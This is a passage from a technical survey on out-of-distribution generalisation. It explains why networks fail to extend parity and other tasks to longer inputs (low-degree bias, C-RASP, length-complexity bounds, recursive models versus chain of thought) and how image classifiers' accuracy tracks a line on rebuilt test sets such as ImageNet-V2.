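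They then fixed the string at 30 bits and varied the number of ones, which stand for −1 here. Training strings had 10 to 20 ones and test strings had 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% within the training range and averaged about 50% outside it, swinging between 0% and nearly 100% depending on the number of ones. The models gave one answer when ones clearly outnumbered zeros and the other when zeros outnumbered ones, so they were right at every other count. Anil and colleagues infer that the models had learned to count ones and compare the total with thresholds rather than to update a running answer.

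When Anil and colleagues changed only settings such as the learning rate and batch size, the models reached roughly the same loss at the training lengths but differed widely at longer ones, so in-distribution loss did not predict performance on longer inputs.

### The rule that fits the short inputs

Abbe and colleagues explain the failure with a theorem about the Hamming ball. For any target function, exactly one function of degree at most r agrees with it on B_r. To see that there is one, take any r + 1 bits of a short input. At least one of them is +1, so

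(x_{i₁} − 1)(x_{i₂} − 1) ⋯ (x_{i_{r+1}} − 1) = 0.

Multiplying this out expresses a product of r + 1 bits in terms of smaller products. Repeating the substitution removes every monomial of degree above r without changing any value on B_r. There is only one such function because there are as many monomials of degree at most r as inputs in B_r, which gives as many coefficients as equations. Since these equations have a solution for every set of labels, each solution is unique.

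For the parity of k bits, the rule has a neat form. Let s be the number of −1s among the k bits, and write C(s, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from s. Parity is (−1)^s, which is (1 − 2)^s, and the binomial theorem expands this into terms (−2)^i C(s, i). The low-degree rule keeps the terms up to i = r:

f_r = 1 − 2s + 4C(s, 2) − … + (−2)^r C(s, r).

If s is at most r, the missing terms are all zero and the rule is exact, but if s is larger, some of them are nonzero. When f_r is written as a sum of monomials, it has a constant term of size C(k−1, r), while parity has no constant term. The squared error of f_r, averaged over all inputs, therefore exceeds C(k−1, r)².

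When k = 3 and r = 1, training includes only the inputs with at most one −1. The formula then gives 1 − 2s, which equals x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.

| Number of −1s | Number of inputs | Parity | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seen) | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 (seen) | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 (unseen) | 3 | +1 | −3 |
| 3 (unseen) | 1 | −1 | −5 |

The rule gets all four short inputs exactly right. It is off by 4 on each of the four longer ones, and only the input with three −1s gets the right sign. Its mean squared error is therefore 16 on the unseen inputs and 8 over all eight, compared with a lower bound of C(2, 1)² = 4. A rule that always answered 0 would have an error of 1.

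Larger cases fail in the same way. As a polynomial in s, f_r has degree r, so it has at most r zeros. Switching sign between each pair of neighbouring lengths from 0 to r uses all of them, so every longer input gets the same sign. This rule would be right at every second length, much as LaMDA was. The match is only partial, because with training strings containing 10 to 20 ones, the min-degree interpolator would answer "even" both above and below the training range, while LaMDA's answers differed between the two ends.

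Longer training examples can make the low-degree rule worse. For 15-bit parity, the rule's squared error is 212 at r = 1 and more than 11 million at r = 7. The bound starts to fall only after r passes the middle of the range.

Those numbers are for the exact min-degree interpolator, which real networks may not learn. Abbe and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on 15-bit parity with radii of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 15, the last of which covers all inputs. As the training inputs got shorter, the learned function contained less of the full parity and more of the low-degree monomials. The network therefore moved gradually towards the low-degree rule, which fits the leakage they had found in multilayer perceptrons on other tasks.

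The theorem explains length failures only in learners biased toward low-degree functions, and that bias can weaken when every bit matters, as it did for the Transformer on four-bit parity. It therefore shows how a language model with this bias would fail, but not that LaMDA had the bias.

### Training on growing lengths

The same bias can speed up learning when long examples are available. On uniformly random inputs, the parity of 30 bits has zero correlation with every smaller product of those bits, so learning part of the product does not reduce a network's loss. On inputs with few −1s, the network can learn in steps. At radius 1, the low-degree rule is the sum of the bits minus a constant, so the network can learn each bit's contribution separately. At radius 2, it has to add products of pairs of bits it has already found.

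Abbe and colleagues turn this into a training method called the degree curriculum. It starts with training examples that have at most a small number of −1s. Each time the training loss falls below a threshold, 0.001 in their experiments, it raises that limit, until it has used the whole training set. They compared this with ordinary training of the same multilayer perceptron on the same examples, using a learning rate they had chosen for ordinary training.

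For 16-bit parity, Abbe and colleagues used radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the curriculum reduced the number of examples needed. For 30-bit parity, they raised the radius one step at a time from 1 to 30. The network learned the function with the curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples. The curriculum worked even though a random sample contains few short examples. Of 100,000 random 30-bit strings, only about 16 have five or fewer −1s. Abbe and colleagues expect the method to work better if the learner can request short examples directly. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) later proved a related advantage in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. When the data mix sparse and dense inputs, under some conditions a two-layer network trained on the sparse ones first can learn large parities, while fully connected networks trained on the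 unordered data need additional steps.

None of this is extrapolation, because the last ball is the entire input space and the training set includes examples of every length. If the 16-bit curriculum stopped at radius 12, its data would be the same as in ordinary training on B₁₂. The low-degree rule that fits those data has the wrong sign on every input with 13 or 15 entries equal to −1. The order of the examples affects how quickly a network fits them, but it adds no information about longer inputs.

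The order of training examples could still affect which rule a network learns when several fit the data. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) tested this by training language models to track a changing state through progressively longer documents. This curriculum had no obvious effect on the kind of algorithm the models learned. Models that learned one algorithm generalised from length 25 to length 50, but those that learned another, which relies on a parity shortcut, did not.

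### When the later positions never vary

In the Hamming ball, every bit is −1 in some training example, and only certain combinations are missing. When test inputs have more bits than training inputs, training gives no information about the later positions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, describe this case by fixing a maximum length N and padding shorter strings with +1s. Every bit after position N₀ is +1 in training, but all N bits vary in testing, so the training data occupy a lower-dimensional part of the test space.

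Length here means the size of the problem, which can differ from the length of the text. Chen and colleagues point out that "1 + 1234" is a shorter string than "123 + 123" but a larger addition problem, because it has four digit positions instead of three.

The min-degree interpolator now fails in a simpler way, because it ignores every bit after the first N₀. On parity it computes the product of the first N₀ bits, which is right for exactly half of all N-bit inputs. Its mean squared error is 2 whatever the lengths, and it never produces the enormous outputs that the Hamming-ball rule does. Chen and colleagues prove that it fails for every target that depends on a later bit.

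They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If two possible targets agree on the training region, the total error of all the functions that fit the training data is the same whichever target is true. The proof relies on Wolpert's theorem and its equal weights, but even without them, something other than the data has to decide between the targets, as with f and g in the spam example. For addition, it might be the assumption that every column of digits follows the same procedure. A few long examples can also help a great deal, and Chen and colleagues stress that having a few is different from having none. If a handful of five-digit sums appear among three-digit ones, a rule that ignores the later digits no longer fits the training data.

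Position encodings, which give a Transformer each item's position in the sequence, are one way to build in such an assumption. An absolute encoding has a separate trained vector for every position, while a relative encoding has a trained number for each distance between two positions. Chen and colleagues compare them in a simplified form of attention, whose output is a weighted sum of the bits up to the last −1, with weights that depend only on positions.

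With absolute encodings that start close to zero, the vectors for positions after N₀ receive no training signal and stay close to zero, so the output on any longer input is also close to zero. With relative encodings, a weight learned for neighbouring bits at position 5 applies equally at position 50. For example, if the target is the bit just before the last −1, only the relative model can learn it from short inputs. The relative model succeeds exactly when the target uses only distances that appeared in training.

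The simplified model can't compute parity, since a weighted sum is not a product. For parity, Chen and colleagues instead trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write out the running parity after each bit. They trained on lengths 1 to 5 and tested up to 10. Ordinary relative encodings did poorly, as did three other schemes. The difficulty is that the distance between a running answer and the bit it depends on grows with the length of the string. Their own encoding, RPE-Square, compares how far the answer and the bit each lie from landmarks such as the start of the string and the equals sign. It generalised better, and so did an existing scheme called Abacus.

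### Algorithms that repeat a step

Parity can be computed at any length by the same short procedure, starting with +1 and multiplying by each bit in turn. Measuring complexity by degree ignores this procedure, so the parity of 30 bits counts as complex as a function of 30 bits can be, and the parity of 31 bits counts as a different, more complex function. The withheld-region framing explains why short examples don't determine the answer on long ones, but it treats a longer problem as a new set of inputs rather than as more rounds of the same procedure.

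A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a stored state, applying the same step at every position. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and Zela, 2024) reports that non-linear recurrent networks handle parity, while popular linear ones such as Mamba fail because they multiply their state only by numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot flip its sign. Allowing negative values let the linear networks solve the task.

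Writing out intermediate steps can give a Transformer something similar, though less reliably. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA to write the running parity, it still failed on longer strings, making mistakes even in early steps that it got right on short ones. They suspected that the model was attending to the wrong bits. A 128-billion-parameter LaMDA did much better without fine-tuning when its prompt contained a few worked examples about coin flips, and it could extend the pattern to as many as 20 flips.

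More careful formats allow generalisation to longer inputs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) trained a Transformer on up to 30 bits, using a format where each step depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. The model generalised to longer strings, but at around 55 bits success depended on the random seed. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained on lengths of 10 to 40 and tested on lengths up to 200. Its results were much worse when it replaced its specially designed position scheme with more standard ones.

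*PAR* (2026) runs a recurrent step once for each element of the input. On a harder task related to parity, tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps, it kept more than 95% accuracy at 16 times the training length. A model that wrote out its reasoning was perfect at the training lengths but had fallen to chance by eight times that length. On a related task, neither a 48-layer network nor a recurrent one whose number of steps wasn't matched to the input length reached twice the training length, so extra depth or repetition alone was not enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary Transformers always get worse at some length. Theories that describe Transformers as running short programs are meant to predict which tasks they can extend to longer inputs.

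## Transformers on longer sequences: how long training examples must be

Weiss and colleagues designed the programming language RASP in 2021 to describe what a Transformer can compute. Zhou and colleagues used a restricted version, RASP-L, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, the study that contains the AND counterexample. They conjectured that a Transformer trained on short inputs will also handle long ones if, and only if, a short RASP-L program solves the task. This is plausible because one program works for inputs of every length, so a network that has learned it, rather than a separate trick for each length, has nothing more to learn when the inputs get longer.

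Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for a related language, C-RASP (counting RASP). The tasks are yes-or-no questions about strings, such as whether a string contains more a's than b's. According to the summary in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, an idealised training procedure generalises to every length on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express.

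### A C-RASP program, line by line

The basic operation in C-RASP counts the positions, up to and including the current one, where a condition holds. Attention can do much the same by weighting all these positions equally, which gives the share of them where the condition holds. A C-RASP program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not".

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* gives a six-line program that checks whether the brackets in a string balance and are never nested more than four deep. Write *opens* and *closes* for the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. At each position, the program works out whether the following are true:

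1. *opens* − *closes* ≥ 0
2. *opens* − *closes* ≤ 4
3. Lines 1 and 2 both hold here.
4. Line 3 has held at every position so far.
5. *opens* = *closes*
6. Lines 4 and 5 both hold.

The answer is the value of line 6 at the last position. Line 1 fails if a closing bracket has no opening bracket to match, and line 2 fails if brackets nest more than four deep. Line 4 counts the positions where line 3 failed and requires that count to be zero. On the string "(())", the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets runs 1, 2, 1, 0, and the program accepts. On "())(" it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The totals match at the end, so line 5 holds, but the program rejects the string because line 1 failed at the third position. The program has two layers because line 4 counts results that depend on earlier counts. None of the six lines depends on the length of the string.

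Parity has no such program. C-RASP can compare the number of −1s with a threshold or with another count, but Huang and colleagues prove that it cannot distinguish even counts from odd ones at every length. This fits what Anil and colleagues inferred about LaMDA, which seemed to compare counts with thresholds.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested this division by training Transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high beyond the training lengths on tasks that C-RASP can express, but fell steadily with string length on the others. This pattern held across random seeds. The existence of a C-RASP program is therefore a good predictor of whether Transformers can extend a task to longer inputs, at least over this range. But the theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees success only once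 the training strings are long enough, and it doesn't specify that length.

### Length complexity

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) try to find how long training examples must be. They rank all programs by complexity, for example by the number of symbols needed to write them, and consider the rules computed by programs of complexity c or less. The length complexity of this collection is the smallest N such that any two different rules in it disagree on at least one string of length N or less.

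No learner can succeed on every rule in the collection if its training strings are all shorter than N. By the definition of N, at least two of the rules agree on all of these strings but differ on a longer one. Whatever the learner returns is wrong for at least one of those two rules, as with f and g in the spam example.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the true rule accepts a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Among strings of length 4 or less, it accepts only 01 and 0011. A rule that accepts only those two strings fits all training strings up to that length but wrongly rejects 000111.

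Strings up to length N are also enough for the minimum-complexity interpolator, a learner that tries programs in order of increasing complexity and returns the first one that fits every training example. If the training data include every string up to length N, each wrong rule that is no more complex than the true one fails on at least one of them. The learner therefore returns the true rule, which is correct at every length. Chen and colleagues call this learner optimal because no learner can do this with shorter strings.

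They work out the length for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. For automata with up to c states, strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough. Parity needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so strings of up to two symbols are enough. There are seven such strings of 0s and 1s, counting the empty one, and they determine what a two-state machine does in each state on each symbol. LaMDA trained on strings of up to 21 bits and still failed on longer ones. The difference comes from how simplicity is measured, since parity is one of the simplest automata but cannot be expressed in C-RASP.

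Chen and colleagues bound the necessary training length for two restricted classes of C-RASP rules. The first consists of one-layer rules of the form a·(number of 1s) − b·(input length) − d > 0, such as majority voting, where a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0. If none of the constants exceeds T in absolute value, the necessary training length grows at most with the square of T. For a class of two-layer rules that compute K yes-or-no values in their first layer, it grows at most like T raised to a power proportional to K.

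### No computable bound for two layers

The length complexity is always finite, since only finitely many programs have complexity c or less and any two different rules give different outputs on some input. However, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute an upper limit on it for general C-RASP programs, even when the programs have only two layers. The result also holds for Transformers with two or more layers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because they can express exactly the same tasks as C-RASP programs.

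The proof starts from Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Any Diophantine equation can be broken down into simple equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. A string can represent a proposed solution by containing each variable's letter as many times as that variable's value. A C-RASP program can then check x + y = z by comparing counts.

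Multiplication takes more work, because C-RASP has no operation that multiplies two counts. The proof gets around this with repeated blocks. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The string (without the spaces) contains two x's, three y's and six z's. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. This forces each block of z's to be as long as the opening block of x's. At every Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's, so the difference is back to zero for the next block. Further lines keep the letters in the right order. The full program joins the pieces for all the steps with separators and checks that each variable has the same count in every piece. It accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.

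Suppose an algorithm could compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program. To decide whether a Diophantine equation has a solution, we could build the equation's program, compute the length needed to distinguish it from a program that rejects every string, and run it on every string up to that length. If it accepted none of them, it would reject all longer strings too, and the equation would have no solution. But Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for every Diophantine equation, so no algorithm can compute the training length.

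### What undecidability means for a particular task

No general method can compute a safe training length from the size of a program, and no general test can determine whether a learner has seen long enough strings. This does not make any single C-RASP task unlearnable. For the bracket task, some finite length is enough for the minimum-complexity learner, which only has to rule out wrong programs that are at most as complex as the right one.

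People can still prove bounds for restricted classes, as Chen and colleagues did. Their two-layer class leaves out constant terms such as the 4 in line 2 of the bracket program, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that the class cannot express the bracket task. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) also prove finite bounds, for modified Transformers with one and two layers, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their two-layer bound is exponential and applies to Transformers whose position-wise functions have limited steepness, but C-RASP programs seem to need unlimited steepness. In a string of n brackets, one extra bracket changes the share of opening brackets by only about 1/n, so a function of the share must become steeper as n grows to detect that change at every length.

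The theorem also concerns perfect accuracy on every string, for the worst programs of a given size. In practice, 99% accuracy on typical strings might be enough, and few training tasks involve checking Diophantine equations. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* offers the result as one reason why trained Transformers fail at long lengths, since they may need to see strings too long to be practical. This is a weak explanation of any particular failure unless the task is shown to be one of the bad cases. A more direct explanation for failure on parity is that C-RASP cannot express it.

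### Fixed precision and the number of examples

Real computers also round numbers inside attention. A Transformer that does so can count only up to a limit, so it cannot do some tasks, including majority voting. With this restriction, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves a computable bound on how long training examples must be. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the network, and no better one is possible, so it can be far too large to be practical. For example, with p bits of precision, a one-layer network can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2^p a's. It agrees with a network that rejects everything on all shorter strings, and for p = 20 the shortest string that separates the two has 1,048,576 symbols.

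These results assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies how many random strings the learner needs. The paper considers fixed-precision Transformers with any number of layers and no position encodings, and describes the difference between the learned network and the true one as a machine that never returns to a state it has left. Such a machine can change state at most C times, where C is the paper's upper bound. If the two networks ever give different outputs, they do so on at least one string of length C or less.

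A random string of length C, however, is unlikely to move the machine forward at every symbol. With an alphabet of s letters, each symbol does so with probability at least 1/s. Let a be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance. For N training strings of length up to K, the bound on the error at all greater lengths is proportional to

1 / (N · a).

With two letters and C = 10, a is 1/1024 at K = 10 and about 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the string length therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Beyond that, longer strings help little because a cannot exceed 1, and adding more strings is more useful. If the strings are shorter than C, the theory gives no guarantee, however many there are.

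Henry and colleagues then trained ordinary Transformers by gradient descent on tasks such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. They kept only runs with 100% training accuracy and tested these on strings five times as long as those in training. Reaching 75% accuracy on the longer strings depended on both the number and the length of the training strings, and longer training strings could make up for having far fewer of them. Harder tasks needed longer strings and more of them, as predicted. The size of the trained network mattered less than the bounds suggest. The bounds are useful for such comparisons but not for choosing a training length, because their constants are enormous at the precision people normally use.

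### Idealised learners and gradient descent

Nobody can run the minimum-complexity interpolator on realistic problems. Even finding the smallest automaton for a set of strings is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Chen and colleagues study the interpolator because the training dynamics of real networks are too difficult to analyse. Impossibility results still apply to real networks, because if no algorithm can learn every rule in a class from strings of a given length, gradient descent can't either. Guarantees may not apply, because gradient descent may settle on a rule that is not the simplest one, or that is simplest by some other measure.

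Henry and colleagues use an idealised learner meant to be closer to gradient descent. It draws network weights at random until they fit the training data, so it favours rules that a large share of all weight settings compute. This share is the rule's volume in parameter space, and *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also studies length generalisation in terms of volume. Gradient descent also favours such rules, but Henry and colleagues call random drawing an imperfect proxy for it, and random drawing leaves out everything that depends on the path training takes.

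*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee a fitted pattern of attention over positions will still solve the task at a greater length. The theorem does not cover the trained Transformer, which also responds to the content of each position, so only experiments can show whether the trained model generalises when those conditions hold.

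### State tracking at twice the training length

In some addition experiments, transformers seem to generalise to longer numbers only once the training examples reach a certain length. Nogueira and colleagues (2021), cited in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, found that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. After training on 30 digits, models could add 60-digit numbers, and adding data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

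On other tasks, longer training strings have not helped so far. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add a sequence of numbers modulo m, which is parity when m = 2. They compared a six-layer Transformer with recurrent networks, including a one-layer LSTM, a standard type. Some networks saw only the final answer in training. Others learned to write out the running totals, either after the whole input or beside each symbol.

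The table gives their results for parity with training lengths of 2 to 20. The third column shows how many examples the best of 15 runs needed to bring the loss on new strings of the same lengths below 0.0001. Requiring perfect accuracy instead made no meaningful difference, so ID accuracy was about 100% at each of these counts. The last column shows accuracy at twice the maximum training length, after training on as many examples as the set-up allowed, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

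| Network | Running totals in training | Examples needed at training lengths | Score at twice the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | not learned | 0.00 |
| Transformer | after the input | 744 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | beside each symbol | about 2,000 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | none | 64 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | after the input | about 13,400 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | beside each symbol | 2 | 1.00 |

The Transformer's score was also close to 0 in every other setting, for all moduli up to 100 and maximum training lengths from 5 to 30. A recurrent design does not guarantee success either. The LSTM failed when it had to write the totals after the input, probably because it had to remember the whole sequence first. Without running totals, it learned parity for lengths up to 30 from 54 examples but scored only 0.02 at twice that length.

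ID accuracy therefore did not help identify which networks would generalise to longer strings, but another ID measurement did. Ebrahimi and colleagues added up the examples that separate models needed for each length and divided the total by the number that a single model needed for all lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. For the Transformer with running totals after the input, on sums modulo 5, the ratio was 0.28, so learning all lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning them separately. Ratios were high where networks generalised to longer strings and 1 or less where they failed. This makes sense if a network that reuses one step at every training length can also reuse it at longer lengths. However, the evidence comes from two synthetic tasks and a handful of architectures, and computing the ratio requires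 a great many training runs.

### Length borrowed from a related task

Long examples of one task can sometimes make up for missing long examples of another. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. In other runs, they also trained each model on a related task with numbers of up to 32 digits, such as subtraction, or adding each column without carrying. Many of these models could add numbers of up to 32 digits, although they had never seen a sum that long. Addition did not improve when the second task was to copy the first of the two numbers, so long inputs alone did not produce the effect.

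The transfer was unreliable. For numbers of up to 16 digits, accuracy rose quickly and stayed stable. Between 17 and 32 digits, it fluctuated during training and varied noticeably among five runs that differed only in their starting weights. Beyond 32 digits, where neither task had any training examples, accuracy remained low.

Length complexity does not cover this case, because it treats each task on its own. The 32-digit subtractions do not rule out any wrong rule for 32-digit addition, but they do affect which rule training finds. Cai and colleagues have some evidence of how this happens. When transfer was successful, the two tasks tended to rely on the same attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Training on ordinary text may have a similar effect. The same researchers fine-tuned versions of SmolLM, a small language model, saved at successive points in its original training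 on text and code. Later versions generalised better to longer sums and larger mazes.

### Recursive models and chain of thought

A language model can also avoid some long inputs by splitting up the problem. In ordinary chain of thought, a model writes all its intermediate steps into one text and can attend to any of it. The recursive models of Yang and colleagues start a new text for each subproblem, solve it there, and pass back only the answer. Yang and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers of both kinds to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10. Both kinds were trained on the same worked solutions, each at most 595 tokens (the units of text a model processes) long. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

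| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (ID) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought and recursive models are equally accurate within the training range. At twice the training length, the chain-of-thought model is about as accurate as guessing one of ten digits at random. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought Transformer can imitate a recursive one with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more parameters, so lack of capacity does not explain this drop. For the same reason, the two models' guarantees for ID accuracy differ only by a constant factor.

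Their explanation is that the full text offers more ways to fit the training data, some of which are simpler than the intended rule. To test this, they added shortcuts to the training data. In one experiment, a value deep inside the worked solution always equalled the final answer in training but not in testing. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% on in-distribution examples to 7.0% on the test examples, where it gave the added value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, fell from 100% to 87.3%. In another experiment, the shortcut was whether the answer stood at an even or odd position in the text. The chain-of-thought model fell from 100% to 9.7%, and the recursive model fell to 99.7%.

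A bias towards simple rules does not stop a learner from adopting the shortcut, since the shortcut can be the simplest rule that fits the training data. In that case, the minimum-complexity interpolator would also use the shortcut, unless the training data included an example where the shortcut fails.

The comparison somewhat favours the recursive model. The training data mark where each subproblem begins and ends, which gives the model the right way to divide up the task, much as Ma and colleagues supplied the right attention mask for parity. A long solution also consists largely of short subproblems like those in training, so for the recursive model many of the test inputs are effectively no longer than the training examples. Its accuracy fell to 76.4% only in the longest group, where some individual subproblems were longer than any it had seen in training.

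## Rebuilt image test sets: accuracy that follows a line

On parity, networks that were all nearly perfect at the training lengths scored anywhere from chance to 100% on longer strings. Image classifiers are much more predictable. Their accuracy usually falls on a new test set with the same classes, but for several such test sets, a classifier's accuracy on the original test set predicts its accuracy on the new one to within about a percentage point.

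CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in a thousand classes. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same test sets from these two benchmarks for almost ten years. Hoeffding's guarantee applies to a model chosen without looking at the test data, so it no longer covered these scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets to see whether the models would score as well on new images.

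### Building the test sets again

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection the original pictures came from, and closely matched the original mix of keywords. Two of them labelled the pictures following the original instructions. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could choose new pictures with selection frequencies similar to the originals'. The 10,000 pictures they kept, ten per class,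 became ImageNet-V2.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows eight of the ImageNet models, from a method that predates deep networks to the best model of 2018.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
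| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The models kept almost the same order, which the total variation inequality does not explain. AlexNet lost 12.5 points, so the old and new distributions are at least about 0.125 apart in total variation. PNASNet's lead over VGG-19 grew from 8.7 points to 10.3, although at a distance of 0.125 the inequality would also allow PNASNet to fall behind.

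### Overfitting or harder pictures

Chance explains little of the drop, because a test set of 10,000 pictures measures a model's accuracy to within about one point. The remaining possible causes are overfitting to the old test pictures and a difference between the old and new distributions. The later, more accurate models lost less accuracy than the earlier ones. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If overfitting were the main cause, the latest models should have lost the most, because they came out of the longest series of adjustments made to improve scores on the old test set. Recht and colleagues conclude that overfitting is an unlikely explanation, although they can't rule out a form of it that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

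They also found that small choices in collecting data have large effects. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using those that workers had selected more often. All three sets contained only correctly labelled pictures.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
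| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule therefore moves accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the whole range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. Models are evidently less accurate on pictures that workers select less often. But selection frequency can't fully explain the difficulty, because the original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than the matched set's, and models classified them much more accurately. People seem to be less affected. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, average human accuracy was not significantly lower on the new pictures that models most often misclassified.

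### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues then examined how widely this pattern holds. They trained many models on data from one distribution, tested each on held-out data from that distribution and on data from another, and plotted one accuracy against the other, with one point per model. The experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations. The models included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture using the labels of the most similar training pictures.

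Before plotting, they put both accuracies on the probit scale. An accuracy a becomes Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the ends of the range, where one percentage point is a large share of the remaining errors. A straight line fitted to plain accuracies can give impossible predictions. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet, 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, predicts −3.6% for a model that scored 15%.

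The table shows how well a straight line on the probit scale fits the results. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
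| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Backgrounds with new textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite task is to identify how people use a piece of land, and the camera-trap task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Miller and colleagues scored models on the camera-trap task by F1, which penalises both missed animals and false alarms, averaged over species. These scores are noisy because many species have ten or fewer test photographs. Even so, an R² of 0.536 leaves almost half the variation unexplained, so "precise linear trend", the researchers' phrase for the whole collection, overstates the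 fit on the camera traps.

A high R² also doesn't guarantee that models with similar accuracy keep their order on the rebuilt test set. The models in these plots range from very poor to excellent, and a line can fit such a wide range very well even when neighbours at the top change places, as PNASNet and NASNet did.

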